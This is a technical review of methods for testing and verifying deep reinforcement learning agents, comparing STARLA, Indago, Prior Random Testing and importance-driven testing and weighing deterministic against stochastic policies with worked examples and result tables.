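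The certainty score also requires a list of actions. At each step, STARLA subtracts the probability of the next most likely action from that of the chosen action, then averages these gaps over the episode. If the two pushes have probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, the gap is 0.04. A deterministic agent always takes its top action, so these probabilities must reflect the network's scores rather than how often the agent takes each action.

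A continuous steering angle has no meaningful runner-up. If the most likely angle is 5 degrees, the next most likely is immeasurably close to it, so the gap between their scores would be zero in every state. A long finite list of angles is also a problem, because an agent that clearly prefers a gentle left turn may still score 5 and 6 degrees almost equally, and STARLA would treat it as very uncertain.

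Total reward is therefore the only one of the three scores that works without a finite list of actions. The small alterations in step 5 would also work with continuous actions, but splicing and fault prediction would not.

### A gap in the grouping rule

Zolfagharian and colleagues state that the agent selects the same action in every state of a group, but their grouping rule doesn't guarantee this. For example, two states with values (4.3, 4.7) and (4.7, 4.3) share a group because both pairs round up to (5, 5), yet the agent pushes right in one and left in the other.

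The claim would be true if grouped states had exactly equal values. With rounding, it still holds in any group where one action's rounded value is higher than all the others, because a higher rounded value always comes from a higher original value. It can fail only where the top two values round to the same number. The agent has little preference in those states, and the certainty score steers the search towards them.

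Larger buckets make such ties more common. For Mountain Car, their other task, Zolfagharian and colleagues chose a bucket size of 500, although the average total reward per episode was −125. The values of the available actions must often have fallen in the same bucket.

A bad match produces a spliced episode containing an action that the agent wouldn't take. The final run should remove most of these episodes, so bad matches probably mainly waste effort, although the run's replay rule allows some substitution of states. In an average Cart-Pole search, STARLA ran 5,441 episodes and confirmed 2,367 of them as failures. Bad matches may account for some of the rest, but the paper doesn't separate the causes.

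Smaller buckets would reduce the problem but make faults harder to predict. The Cart-Pole data contained about 250,000 distinct states:

| Bucket size | Groups | Accuracy of fault prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| 10 | 48 | 79% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% |

With the smallest buckets, the classifier did no better than always predicting "no fault", which would have been right for about 65 percent of the episodes in the data. The groups averaged only 1.3 states each, so the classifier had very little to generalize from.

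The same thing would happen with a longer list of actions. Each extra action adds a condition to the grouping rule, which can only split groups further. With a fixed number of episodes, the tester would have to accept poorer predictions or use larger buckets, which put more conflicting states together.

Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, reuses the grouping rule in a monitor that watches a running agent and predicts safety violations. The best bucket sizes there were much smaller, 0.11 for Cart-Pole and 5 for Mountain Car. The monitor doesn't splice episodes, and Zolfagharian chose the sizes by how early and accurately it could give a warning, so the best size evidently depends on the purpose. The monitor still needs a value for every action.

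### STARLA against random testing

In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock a car with a weak engine back and forth to get it up a hill. It can accelerate left or right, or do nothing, and Zolfagharian and colleagues count an episode as faulty if the car crosses the left edge. They trained one deep Q-learning agent for this task and one for Cart-Pole, ran STARLA 20 times on each, and drew 100 random samples with the same number of episodes for comparison.

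They counted the budget both with and without the 1,500 starting episodes. The episodes might be left out if the agent's supplier had already run them. When they are included, any faults in them count towards STARLA's total.

| Task | Starting episodes | Episodes in budget | Faulty, STARLA | Faulty, random | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart-Pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
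| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

All four differences are statistically significant but modest, and the comparison favours STARLA in some ways. Neither scenario counts the training episodes towards STARLA's total. Equal numbers of episodes can also take unequal time, and a STARLA search took an average of 89 minutes on Cart-Pole, where a simulation is very quick. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing might find more faults in simple environments with fast simulators. They argue for using STARLA when simulators are slow, but they didn't test it with slow simulators.

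Faults were also easy to find, since a third of the random Cart-Pole episodes were faulty. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well STARLA would work on a well-trained agent that fails once in a thousand runs.

STARLA's more distinctive product is an explanation of the failures. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to tell faulty episodes from safe ones by the groups they pass through, with a median precision and recall of about 99 percent on Cart-Pole. One of the resulting rules, which an engineer can act on, describes a cart close to the right-hand border while the pole leans steeply to the right. The agent has to push right to keep the pole from falling, and the cart crosses the border. The rules depend on the same groups as the search, so they also require a finite list of actions.

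### The reasons for the restriction

Zolfagharian and colleagues give simpler search operators and fewer possible episodes as their reasons for the restriction. The first reason is plainly true, given how splicing works.

A longer list of actions increases the number of action sequences that can be formed, and therefore the number of candidates that splicing might produce. It doesn't increase the number of episodes that a deterministic agent can carry out, because the agent takes only one action in each state. The restriction mostly keeps the search from considering episodes that would never happen.

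Both reasons concern the convenience of the method. Safety-critical practice is cited to support the restriction to deterministic policies, but not the restriction to discrete actions. Some safety-critical systems do have discrete actions. Collision-avoidance software for aircraft, for example, issues one of a few standard advisories. But steering, braking and moving a robot's joints are naturally continuous. The running example in the STARLA paper is a self-driving car that can turn left, turn right, go straight or do nothing, and a real car would need finer control to stay in its lane.

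### Writing the property for a verifier

Step-wise verification adapts to continuous actions much more easily. Marzari and colleagues use the example of a robot that must not drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Its policy has one output each for forward, left and right, and takes the action with the highest output. The set of inputs to check contains the sensor readings for an obstacle ahead, with some allowance for noise. The robot drives forward when

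y(forward) ≥ y(left) and y(forward) ≥ y(right)

so these two inequalities define the unsafe outputs. With n actions, there are n − 1 inequalities. (The survey's example actually prints the opposite condition, which describes the safe outputs, although its general definition calls for the unsafe ones.)

Only the order of the outputs matters here, so bounding the difference between two outputs works better than bounding each one separately. Suppose "forward" ranges from 2 to 5 and "left" from 4 to 9. Because these ranges overlap, they can't prove that "left" is always higher. "Left" might still exceed "forward" by at least 1 for every reading, and a bound on the difference could prove it.

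If the robot's action is a turning angle, the network's output is the command itself, and the property is a range of angles. If an engineer requires a turn of at least 20 degrees in either direction, the unsafe outputs are the angles between −20 and 20 degrees. For a mixed action space, the unsafe set can combine both forms, as in "reverse gear has the highest output, and the throttle is above 0.5".

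Marzari and colleagues' definition allows outputs to be control commands, even though their background section assumes a finite set of actions. The proofs about the taxiing aircraft in the previous section also bounded a continuous steering angle. Step-wise verification can therefore handle continuous actions, although the survey's step-wise benchmarks use only discrete ones.

Continuous actions make the property harder to write. "Never drive forward" can be written without any physics, but a 20-degree turn might be too little at high speed and more than enough at walking pace. A threshold strict enough for the worst case will flag many harmless commands. The engineer can group the inputs by speed and distance and set a threshold for each group, or switch to closed-loop verification, which takes more computation but where the property is simply that the robot never hits anything.

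### The cost of discretising

A tester can also turn a continuous action into a list of discrete actions by allowing only certain levels of each control, which is practical when there are few controls. Three levels each for throttle and steering give 9 actions, and 21 levels each give 441.

The number of discrete actions grows exponentially with the number of controls. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested an agent that controls a simulated humanoid robot with 17 powered joints. If each joint had only three levels (push one way, push the other way, or do nothing), the agent would have 3¹⁷ = 129,140,163 actions. With five levels, it would have about 763 billion.

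STARLA's grouping rule would need 129 million values for each state of this robot. At four bytes per value, that is roughly 517 megabytes per state, and the Cart-Pole data alone contained a quarter of a million states. A network could score the three levels of each joint separately with only 51 outputs, but those scores don't give the value of a complete action, which the grouping rule needs for its comparisons, because the value of bending the knee depends on what the hip is doing.

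Discretising doesn't change what a test result means if the product itself has only the levels used in the test. But if the product steers continuously and the tester rounds its commands, the tester is testing a different controller. With levels at −30, 0 and 30 degrees, a command of 14 degrees becomes 0 and a command of 16 becomes 30. An agent that keeps its lane through corrections of 2 degrees would drive straight in the test until it drifted out of the lane, a failure caused by the rounding. The test could also miss a real failure that happens only at 14 degrees.

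More levels make the rounding error smaller, but behaviour between the levels remains unexamined. To extend a result to the angles between levels, the tester would need a bound on how much the outcome can change from one level to the next. Such bounds are hard to obtain near an obstacle, where a change of one degree can turn a near miss into a crash.

### Searching over environment configurations

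The alternative is to search for environment configurations in which the agent fails, without changing its actions. MDPFuzz does this, and newer tools differ mainly in how they predict which configurations will lead to failure.

Indago, a tool by Biagiola and Tonella, learns from the agent's failures during training. In their parking task, a configuration consists of the target space, the car's position and heading, and which of the 20 spaces are occupied. The agent trains on thousands of configurations, and a log records whether it succeeded in each. Indago discards the earliest episodes, when the agent almost always failed, and trains a small network to predict failure from the configuration alone.

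Indago then searches for configurations with a high predicted chance of failure. At each step it can calculate which setting most affects the prediction and change that setting in the direction that makes predicted failure more likely. The agent runs only in the best configuration from each search. Indago never uses the agent's actions.

Biagiola and Tonella tested three agents with continuous actions: the humanoid, a parking agent, and a driving agent that reads camera images. The parking and driving agents control throttle and steering. Each method produced 100 configurations per agent, and they repeated this ten times. "Sampling" in the table is an earlier method that generates many random configurations and runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. Indago has two rows, one for hill climbing, which improves one configuration step by step, and one for a genetic algorithm,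 which evolves a population of configurations. Both searches started from training failures.

| Average failures per 100 configurations | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The driving result is striking because the failure predictor was poor. On held-out training data, only a quarter of its failure predictions were right, and it caught 12 percent of the failures. A search can apparently work with only rough guidance. After some extra training, the agents learned to succeed in every failing configuration, so none of them was impossible.

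However, Biagiola and Tonella found more failures in the parking agent with a simpler method than with either version of Indago. They reran the trained agent in configurations where it had failed during training, which produced 31 failures. In driving, the same method produced 13, about as many as hill climbing.

Replaying old failures works only if the agent hasn't overcome them. Biagiola and Tonella trained a second set of agents in easier environments, and replay found an average of 1 failure for parking, 1 for the humanoid and 2 for driving. A version of Indago that predicts how close the agent will come to failing found 3 for parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 for driving. It still makes sense to try replay first, since it takes almost no effort.

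The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but many of them were alike. To find more varied failures, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, extended Indago into INDAGO-Nexus, a multi-objective search for configurations that have a high predicted chance of failure and are far from those already selected. They counted distinct failures by grouping the failing runs by the path the agent took.

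Over 50 runs, INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 7 distinct parking failures to Indago's 5, and 5.5 distinct driving failures to Indago's 3. Both found one on the humanoid. INDAGO-Nexus also reached its first failure 18 to 67 percent sooner, but it found fewer parking failures in total, 10 compared with Indago's 14.5.

Bartlett and colleagues compared their tool only with Indago's genetic algorithm, because that version had found the most failures. But Biagiola and Tonella had already found that hill climbing produces much more varied failures and had recommended it for that reason. Comparing with hill climbing would have been a harder test of a tool built to find diverse failures.

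### Prior Random Testing

Both versions of Indago need training logs, which an outside tester may not have. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replace the logs with human judgement. Their method, Prior Random Testing, uses no data on states, actions or rewards. Instead, the tester specifies which starting values should make the task hardest. For Cart-Pole, these are the extreme values, with the cart far from the centre and moving fast, and the pole already tilting.

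The method then spreads its tests evenly over the possible starting conditions, beginning with the hard ones. Suppose one setting runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap between tests is 0.5, 0.2 from the nearest test. The endpoint 1 is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the next test goes at or near 1. With several settings, the method first picks a value for the setting with the widest gap, keeps only the earlier tests close to that value, and repeats this for the remaining settings.

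This procedure is biased towards the edges of the range. If the hardest cases are in the middle, a simple formula swaps the middle and the edges.

Lin and colleagues used much better agents than the STARLA study did; theirs failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. They measured how many tests each method needed to find one failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Tests to first failure | Cart-Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
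|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |

Prior Random Testing needed between 58 and 87 percent fewer tests than random testing. MDPFuzz did badly on Cart-Pole because it searches for low rewards, and every successful Cart-Pole run earns the same reward. It did very well on Mountain Car, where low rewards surround the failures. But its count of 96 tests apparently excludes 2,000 preparatory runs, and including them would bring it close to random testing.

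Lin and colleagues' guess for Mountain Car was also slightly off. They expected the hardest starting position to be at the bottom of the valley, around −0.5, but the failures clustered near −0.3. Because the tests were spread evenly, the method still found the failures, but more slowly. Guesses would presumably be worse in an unfamiliar environment than they were for four well-known benchmarks.

The Prior Random Testing paper is inconsistent about whether its Lunar Lander and Mountain Car agents had discrete or continuous actions. This would determine whether STARLA could run on them, but it does not matter for Prior Random Testing, which clearly handled both Cart-Pole's two discrete pushes and the humanoid's 17 continuous torques.

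### What these methods give up

A method that searches over configurations doesn't control what happens after the episode starts. STARLA can tilt the pole at step 90 and test how the agent reacts, whereas Indago and Prior Random Testing can reach that situation only by finding a starting configuration that leads to it. Similarly, they can search over when a pedestrian steps out, such as after eight seconds, only if the simulator exposes the timing as a setting.

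These methods also provide less information about why an agent fails. Indago can report that the parking agent fails when it starts with a certain heading and certain neighbours, but not which steering command caused the crash. Engineers would have to work that out from a recording of the run.

There is no direct evidence on which approach finds more failures when both can run. Lin and colleagues left STARLA and Indago out of their experiments and noted that these two methods rely on training data.

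A complicated agent can be hard to test even when the method ignores its actions. The humanoid's starting position and motion take 47 numbers to describe, so testing every combination of just two values for each would require 2⁴⁷ tests, about 140 trillion. Most of the configuration searches did poorly on the humanoid. Indago found at most 4 failures per 100 configurations with the first humanoid agent, although the version that predicts near-failures found 12 with the second. INDAGO-Nexus brought no gain in distinct failures. Prior Random Testing had its smallest advantage over random testing here, and its lead over two of the other tools compared was not statistically significant.

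## Deterministic and stochastic policies

STARLA and importance-driven testing both require a deterministic policy, one that never chooses actions at random. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this requirement by appealing to practice in safety-critical settings. Whether that defence works depends partly on how the agent became deterministic.

### How an agent becomes deterministic

Some agents, including those trained by deep Q-learning, are deterministic by design. For continuous actions, algorithms such as DDPG and TD3 train a network that outputs a single action for each state. These agents still need random exploration while they learn, but according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, it usually comes from noise added outside the policy. Removing the noise does not change the trained policy.

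Other algorithms, including REINFORCE and PPO, train a stochastic policy. Engineers can make it deterministic after training by having it always take its most likely action. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi et al., 2024) studies a version of this for continuous actions. During training, the agent in state s takes the action μ(s) + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero. Switching off the noise leaves the deterministic policy μ(s).

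Converting a stochastic policy to a deterministic one by averaging its actions can fail. Suppose a policy avoids an obstacle by steering 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half. Its average action is to drive straight into the obstacle. This can't happen with the usual bell-shaped noise, because the average action is then also the most likely one. Choosing the most likely action instead requires a tie-breaking rule when two actions are equally likely, and *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes one in its definition of the conversion.

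Fixing the random seed also makes an agent repeatable. The seed is the starting number for a computer's random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot software, writes a randomly drawn action as a = f(z, ε), where z is the agent's input and ε is the random draw. When the whole sequence of draws is fixed, f is a deterministic function, and the episode replays exactly if the environment also behaves the same way each time.

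Even with a fixed seed, a stochastic policy's action doesn't depend on the observation alone. A seeded Cart-Pole agent might push left on its first visit to a state and right on its second, because the random number generator's state has changed. This undermines the splicing step in STARLA, which assumes that the agent will continue in the same way from any matching state. Passing a test with one seed also doesn't rule out a crash with another, so if the product picks a new seed each time it starts, the tester has to treat the agent as stochastic.

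### The safety argument for determinism

Zolfagharian and colleagues make their case in a single sentence. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Randomised actions are unacceptable in safety-critical domains.
2. The agents that engineers deploy in those domains are therefore deterministic.
3. Testing deterministic policies therefore covers the agents that engineers deploy there.

Montenegro and colleagues write that stochastic policies typically fall short of the reliability, safety and traceability standards for autonomous driving, industrial plants and robot controllers, but they name no standard and cite no source for this.

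*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) offers a more concrete reason, a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel. The fuel problem arises when training limits only an average. Suppose a car has 4 litres of fuel, the fast route takes 6 litres and the slow route takes 2. A policy that picks each route half the time uses 4 litres on average, so it meets the limit, but half of its trips end with an empty tank. A deterministic policy under the same limit has to take the slow route every time. (A limit on every trip, rather than on the average, would rule out the random policy as well.)

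The lane-changing example is less convincing, because a deterministic car could behave just as erratically. Suppose it estimates the value of staying in its lane at 4.71 and of changing lanes at 4.70. A little sensor noise could reverse the order several times a second. An agent must respond similarly to similar observations to be predictable in traffic, but determinism guarantees the same response only when the observations are identical.

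Traceability is also easier to achieve than the objection suggests. If the software logs every random draw, as the design in *Retriever* allows, an investigator can replay the agent's decisions after an accident and see what led to each one. However, the log doesn't make it possible to predict the agent's actions before the journey.

The need for backup options is a weak reason to consider a stochastic policy safer than a deterministic one. *Estimating Optimal Infinite Horizon Dynamic Treatment Regimes via pT-Learning* (2021), which concerns rules for choosing medical treatments, argues that a stochastic policy provides these options in an unexpected situation and a deterministic one doesn't. But a deterministic policy that ranks its actions also has a second choice, and a doctor can turn to it without letting a random draw decide the treatment.

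There is decent evidence that conversion is common. Montenegro and colleagues describe it as fairly common practice and point to software libraries and benchmarks that use it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* calls it a common setting, and *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies it to control tasks with safety-style constraints. But these works describe research practice, and none of them counts the agents in commercial use. A claim about what engineers should deploy also doesn't establish what they do deploy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes stochastic policies as still central in some areas, including exploration where safety matters and language modelling.

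Even if every deployed agent were deterministic, the argument would cover them only if the tester ran the deployed version. If a tester makes a stochastic policy deterministic just so that a method applies, and then deploys the stochastic version, the tested agent differs from the deployed one.

### A fair coin against a fixed rule

Determinism has the best theoretical support in tasks where the agent observes the full state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, start from the known result that every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, so an agent in such a task loses nothing by giving up randomness. They then show that this no longer holds when two states produce the same observation.

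For example, an agent might be in a corridor with three positions, where the goal is the middle one. The agent starts on one side of the goal, but its sensor gives the same reading on both sides. It can move left or right, and if it moves away from the goal, it hits a wall and stays where it is.

A deterministic agent without memory must make the same move every time it gets this reading. If the move is "right", the agent reaches the goal in one step when it starts on the left side and never reaches it when it starts on the right side. If the move is "left", the reverse happens.

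An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step gets there from both. The expected number of steps, T, satisfies

T = 1 + ½T

because the agent always takes one step and has an even chance of being no further on afterwards. So T = 2. The chance that the agent is still wandering after ten steps is 1 in 1,024.

The original example of Singh and colleagues uses rewards instead of a goal. It has two actions and two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other gives −R and leaves it in place. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other. A policy that always takes the same action receives R at most once, and then −R forever. A policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability receives an average of zero at every step. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best deterministic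 policy has an expected discounted return of 1 − 9 = −8, compared with 0 for the random policy. Increasing R makes this gap arbitrarily large.

An agent with memory could do better than one that flips a coin, without ever acting at random. In the corridor, it could try "right" first and then "left" if that didn't work, which would take one step to reach the goal from the left side and two from the right. Singh and colleagues make the same point about their own example. An agent that alternates between the two actions loses R at most once and then gains R at every step, which is worth at least 8 with the numbers above.

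Given this reply, the corridor example doesn't show that agents need randomness. But Singh and colleagues object that using memory to estimate the hidden state takes a lot of computation and usually relies on strong assumptions, such as knowing the number of states in advance. Williams and Singh call such methods "notoriously expensive" in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Avoiding memory can also be difficult. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

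The alternating agent uses memory to act deterministically, but its action depends on its last action as well as its current observation, so methods that require a function from observations to actions don't apply to it. One bit of memory is easy to handle because the tester can add it to the state, which doubles the number of states. A recurrent network's memory is far harder to handle, as the section on input types explained.

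### Opponents and identical agents

Memory doesn't help a deterministic agent against an opponent who can learn its rule. Suppose a robot guards two doors and can watch only one at a time. If it always watches the left door, an intruder who knows this will use the right door and never be caught. If it alternates, the intruder can learn the pattern and time the attempt. If it tosses a coin each time, it catches half of all attempts, however long the intruder has studied it.

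*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) lists adversarial environments among the reasons for using stochastic policies. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) gives the same reason, along with partial observability. Neither work measures the benefit in an experiment, but an opponent can exploit a policy whose actions it can predict. This reasoning clearly applies to security patrols and much less to a controller that keeps a lift level.

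Bacci and Parker also mention breaking symmetries. If two identical robots reach a narrow doorway together and follow the same deterministic rule, they may both go and block each other, or both wait, for as long as their observations match. If each robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go or wait, exactly one goes on half of the attempts, on average. However, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* lists coordination between agents as a strength of deterministic policies. Both claims are plausible, because agents with different roles benefit from being able to predict each other, while identical agents first need a way to act differently.

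An engineer could make the guard robot's behavior repeatable by giving it a secret random seed. The engineer could then replay any shift, and the intruder still couldn't predict what the robot would do. But a tester would still have to consider many seeds, so testing would take no less work.

### What conversion does to behaviour

Montenegro and colleagues prove a limit on how much an agent's average return can change when the noise is switched off:

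|J_D − J_A| ≤ L × √d × σ

Here J_D is the expected return of the deterministic policy, and J_A is the expected return of the noisy one. d is the number of action dimensions, σ is the size of the noise, and L measures how sensitive the return is to small changes in the actions. The difference between J_D and J_A shrinks to zero as the noise does.

The bound is probably too loose to certify much. L can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor γ of 0.99. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so even moderate noise could make the bound larger than any possible difference in return. The theorem also assumes that small changes in the actions have limited effects, which is doubtful near an obstacle. And it concerns average return, which may barely change when a crash becomes slightly more likely.

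*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) provides direct evidence about safety. Gross and Spieker trained agents with PPO on three small games and calculated the probability of certain events for both the actual stochastic policy and a deterministic version that always takes the most likely action. Making the policy deterministic made no visible difference in two of the games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, both versions got across with probability 0.7. In Avoidance, where the agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid, both collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84.

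In Crazy Climber, the agent climbs a wall and has to avoid falling objects. The collision probability was 0.0 for the converted agent and 1.0 for the stochastic agent. A tester who checked only the most likely actions would have approved the stochastic agent, even though it was certain to be hit eventually.

The contrast is slightly smaller than it looks because the Crazy Climber calculation had no time limit. An agent with a 0.1 percent chance of a collision at each step has a 63 percent chance of at least one collision within 1,000 steps and a 99.995 percent chance within 10,000. A result of 1.0 is therefore compatible with an agent that rarely makes mistakes. The result also supports making the deployed agent deterministic, since the deterministic version never collided in the model. In the corridor, however, this conversion would turn an agent that always reaches the goal into one that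 never reaches it from one side. Conversion can help or harm depending on the agent, so the tester has to check the version that will be used.

### Importance-driven testing

Importance-driven testing shows how much a tester can gain from determinism. Apart from the finite model with known probabilities, the method of Pranger and colleagues needs a safety property and a threshold for the probability of satisfying it. It then works in rounds:

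1. For each state, calculate the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could have from there, given the decisions already known. These are the optimistic and pessimistic estimates.
2. Mark a state as safe if its pessimistic estimate reaches the threshold, and as unsafe if its optimistic estimate falls below it.
3. Rank the states by importance. A state's importance is the difference between the optimistic estimates for its best and worst actions.
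4. Ask the policy for its action in the most important states, and delete all the other actions in those states from the model.
5. Repeat until the two estimates nearly agree everywhere, or until the testing budget runs out.

Suppose a robot in a corridor can stop, which is safe, or drive ahead to the edge of a lava pit. At the edge, it can turn away safely or drive ahead into the lava. Before any queries, both states have an optimistic estimate of 1 and a pessimistic estimate of 0. The edge has an importance of 1, because one action there is safe and the other is fatal. The corridor has an importance of 0, because the robot could still be safe after either action.

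The method therefore queries the edge first. If the policy turns away, the edge is safe, and so is the corridor, since both of its actions now lead to safety. A single query has then proved both states safe. If the policy drives into the lava instead, the edge is unsafe and the importance of the corridor rises to 1, so the method queries the corridor next. The search works backwards from the hazard until it has found every state from which the policy reaches it.

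Pranger and colleagues first tried the method on a 196-state grid with lava and slippery tiles. After 33 queries, they had proved that the agent was safe when starting from 145 of the states and unsafe when starting from the other 51. When they queried states in random order, they had to query nearly all of them.

A second experiment used a model of a drone flying between buildings in the wind, with 25,517 states and a required safety probability of 0.95. The experiment covered policies for five levels of wind noise. At the three lowest levels, the policies were safe from every state where safety was possible. At the two highest, they were unsafe from 15 and 775 of these states. The method used to create the policies was designed to produce safe controllers, so finding any such failures was a useful result. At one of the lower noise levels, the full check took 270 seconds, compared with 1,793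 seconds in random order.

With a budget of 50,000 queries, random testing recorded 613 failed tests for the policy with 15 avoidable failure states. Many of those failures were presumably repeats, chance failures within the permitted 5 percent, or tests that started in states where no policy could have been safe. Unlike a list of failed tests, the model-based method separates these cases.

The guarantee holds only for the model, and it does not hold at all in the version for larger problems. Pranger and colleagues used that version on the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states. It groups similar states into clusters, tests a fifth of each cluster, and marks the whole cluster as safe if every test passes. This needed up to five times fewer tests, but it can miss unsafe behaviour in untested states.

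### Why one query is not enough for a stochastic policy

The method works only if a single query reveals everything about a decision. Suppose the robot at the edge of the lava turns away 99 percent of the time and drives in 1 percent of the time. One query will almost certainly return "turn". The method then deletes the fatal action and reports a safety probability of 1, when the true probability is 0.99 per visit. Over 100 visits, the robot has a 63 percent chance of driving into the lava.

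Querying more states doesn't solve the problem. If the policy erred 1 percent of the time in each of the 33 states queried on the lava grid, querying each state once would have a 72 percent chance of revealing no errors. A tester would need 299 queries in a single state to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error there.

A tester who can read the network's output, not just the chosen actions, can do better by reading the action probabilities directly. One query then gives the policy's whole action distribution in that state, and the tester can weight actions by their probability instead of deleting them. The bounds would still hold in states not yet queried, because a random mixture of actions can't be safer than the safest of them or more dangerous than the most dangerous. Pranger and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

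### How many repeat runs a tester needs

Without a model, a tester can only run the agent repeatedly. Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate of p or higher with 95 percent confidence, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, the tester needs 2,995 runs without a failure, or approximately 3/p. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,740 runs in total to rule out the same failure rate.

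The table applies this to the STARLA budget of 6,941 episodes from the first section, assuming that the environment adds no randomness.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean runs needed per configuration | Configurations covered by 6,941 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0 |

Even if none of the 30 runs per configuration assumed in the first section fails, they rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 percent. In safety-critical use, a failure rate of one in a thousand may be far too high, so testing stochastic agents one configuration at a time is close to infeasible.

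The number of test runs needed depends heavily on what the tester wants to claim. To bound the average failure rate in normal use, the tester can draw a new configuration at random for every run. If 2,995 runs then pass without a failure, they exclude an average rate of 0.1 percent, whether the policy is deterministic or stochastic. A stochastic policy requires more runs only when the tester wants to know about each configuration separately, for example to show that no particular junction is dangerous. The average failure rate can be low even if the agent fails half the time at one junction, as long as it rarely goes there.

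Randomness in the environment increases the number of test runs needed, just as randomness in the policy does, so even a deterministic agent needs repeat runs in random traffic.

### Verifying stochastic policies

Verification methods can avoid repeat runs by calculating with the probabilities directly. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bacci and Parker, does this for deterministic policies when the only randomness comes from faults, such as a motor that sometimes fails to respond. Their 2022 method extends the approach to policies that choose actions at random.

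States in the model are continuous, so the method groups them into regions and calculates a range for the probability of each action within a region. Suppose a car can accelerate or brake, and within one region the network's score for accelerating varies between 0 and 1 and its score for braking between 1 and 2. The network converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^score for one action by the sum of e^score over all actions. The probability of accelerating is therefore at least 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, and at most e/(e + e) = 0.5. If this range is too wide, the method splits the region and recalculates.

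It then follows the regions forward for a fixed number of steps, always assuming the most dangerous probabilities within each range. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure from any starting state. Bacci and Parker tested it on three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 units for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other two. The table gives the lowest bound they obtained for each task and the shortest time they took to obtain it.

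| Task | Steps covered | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small starting region | 20 | 0 | 1 min |
| Bouncing ball, large starting region | 20 | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69 min |

The step counts are mostly the largest that Bacci and Parker could check in three hours. In the cruise control task, they also cover very little time. A car that starts 3 metres behind the one in front and closes at 4 metres per second will hit it after about 0.84 seconds, even if it brakes as hard as the task allows. The stated starting conditions appear to include this case, so a bound of 3.1 percent can hold only if the seven steps take less time than that.

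The shape of the regions also affects the result. For the bouncing ball with the large starting region, the calculation with eight-sided regions proved that the agent never failed within 20 steps. With rectangular regions and otherwise identical settings, it gave an upper bound of 0.63 for the same agent. A high bound can therefore result from too coarse a calculation, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the agent is dangerous.

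Gross and Spieker avoid regions by requiring a finite number of states. Their method begins at the starting state and adds every state that the policy could reach. It then combines the probabilities of the policy and the environment:

P(s → s′) = sum over all actions a of π(a | s) × P(s, a, s′)

In one example, the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, so this route contributes 0.06 to the probability of reaching that state. The resulting model has no choices left, and Storm, a standard program, calculates the probability of failure exactly. The method uses only the network's output, so it works with networks of any size. The largest network in the experiments had two layers and 1,024 neurons.

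Their experiments also measure the cost of including the randomness:

| Task and event | States, likeliest action only | States, stochastic policy | Time, likeliest action only | Time, stochastic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, gets across | 123 | 496 | 2.5 s | 11 s |
| Freeway, turns back | 21 | 272 | 0.5 s | 6 s |
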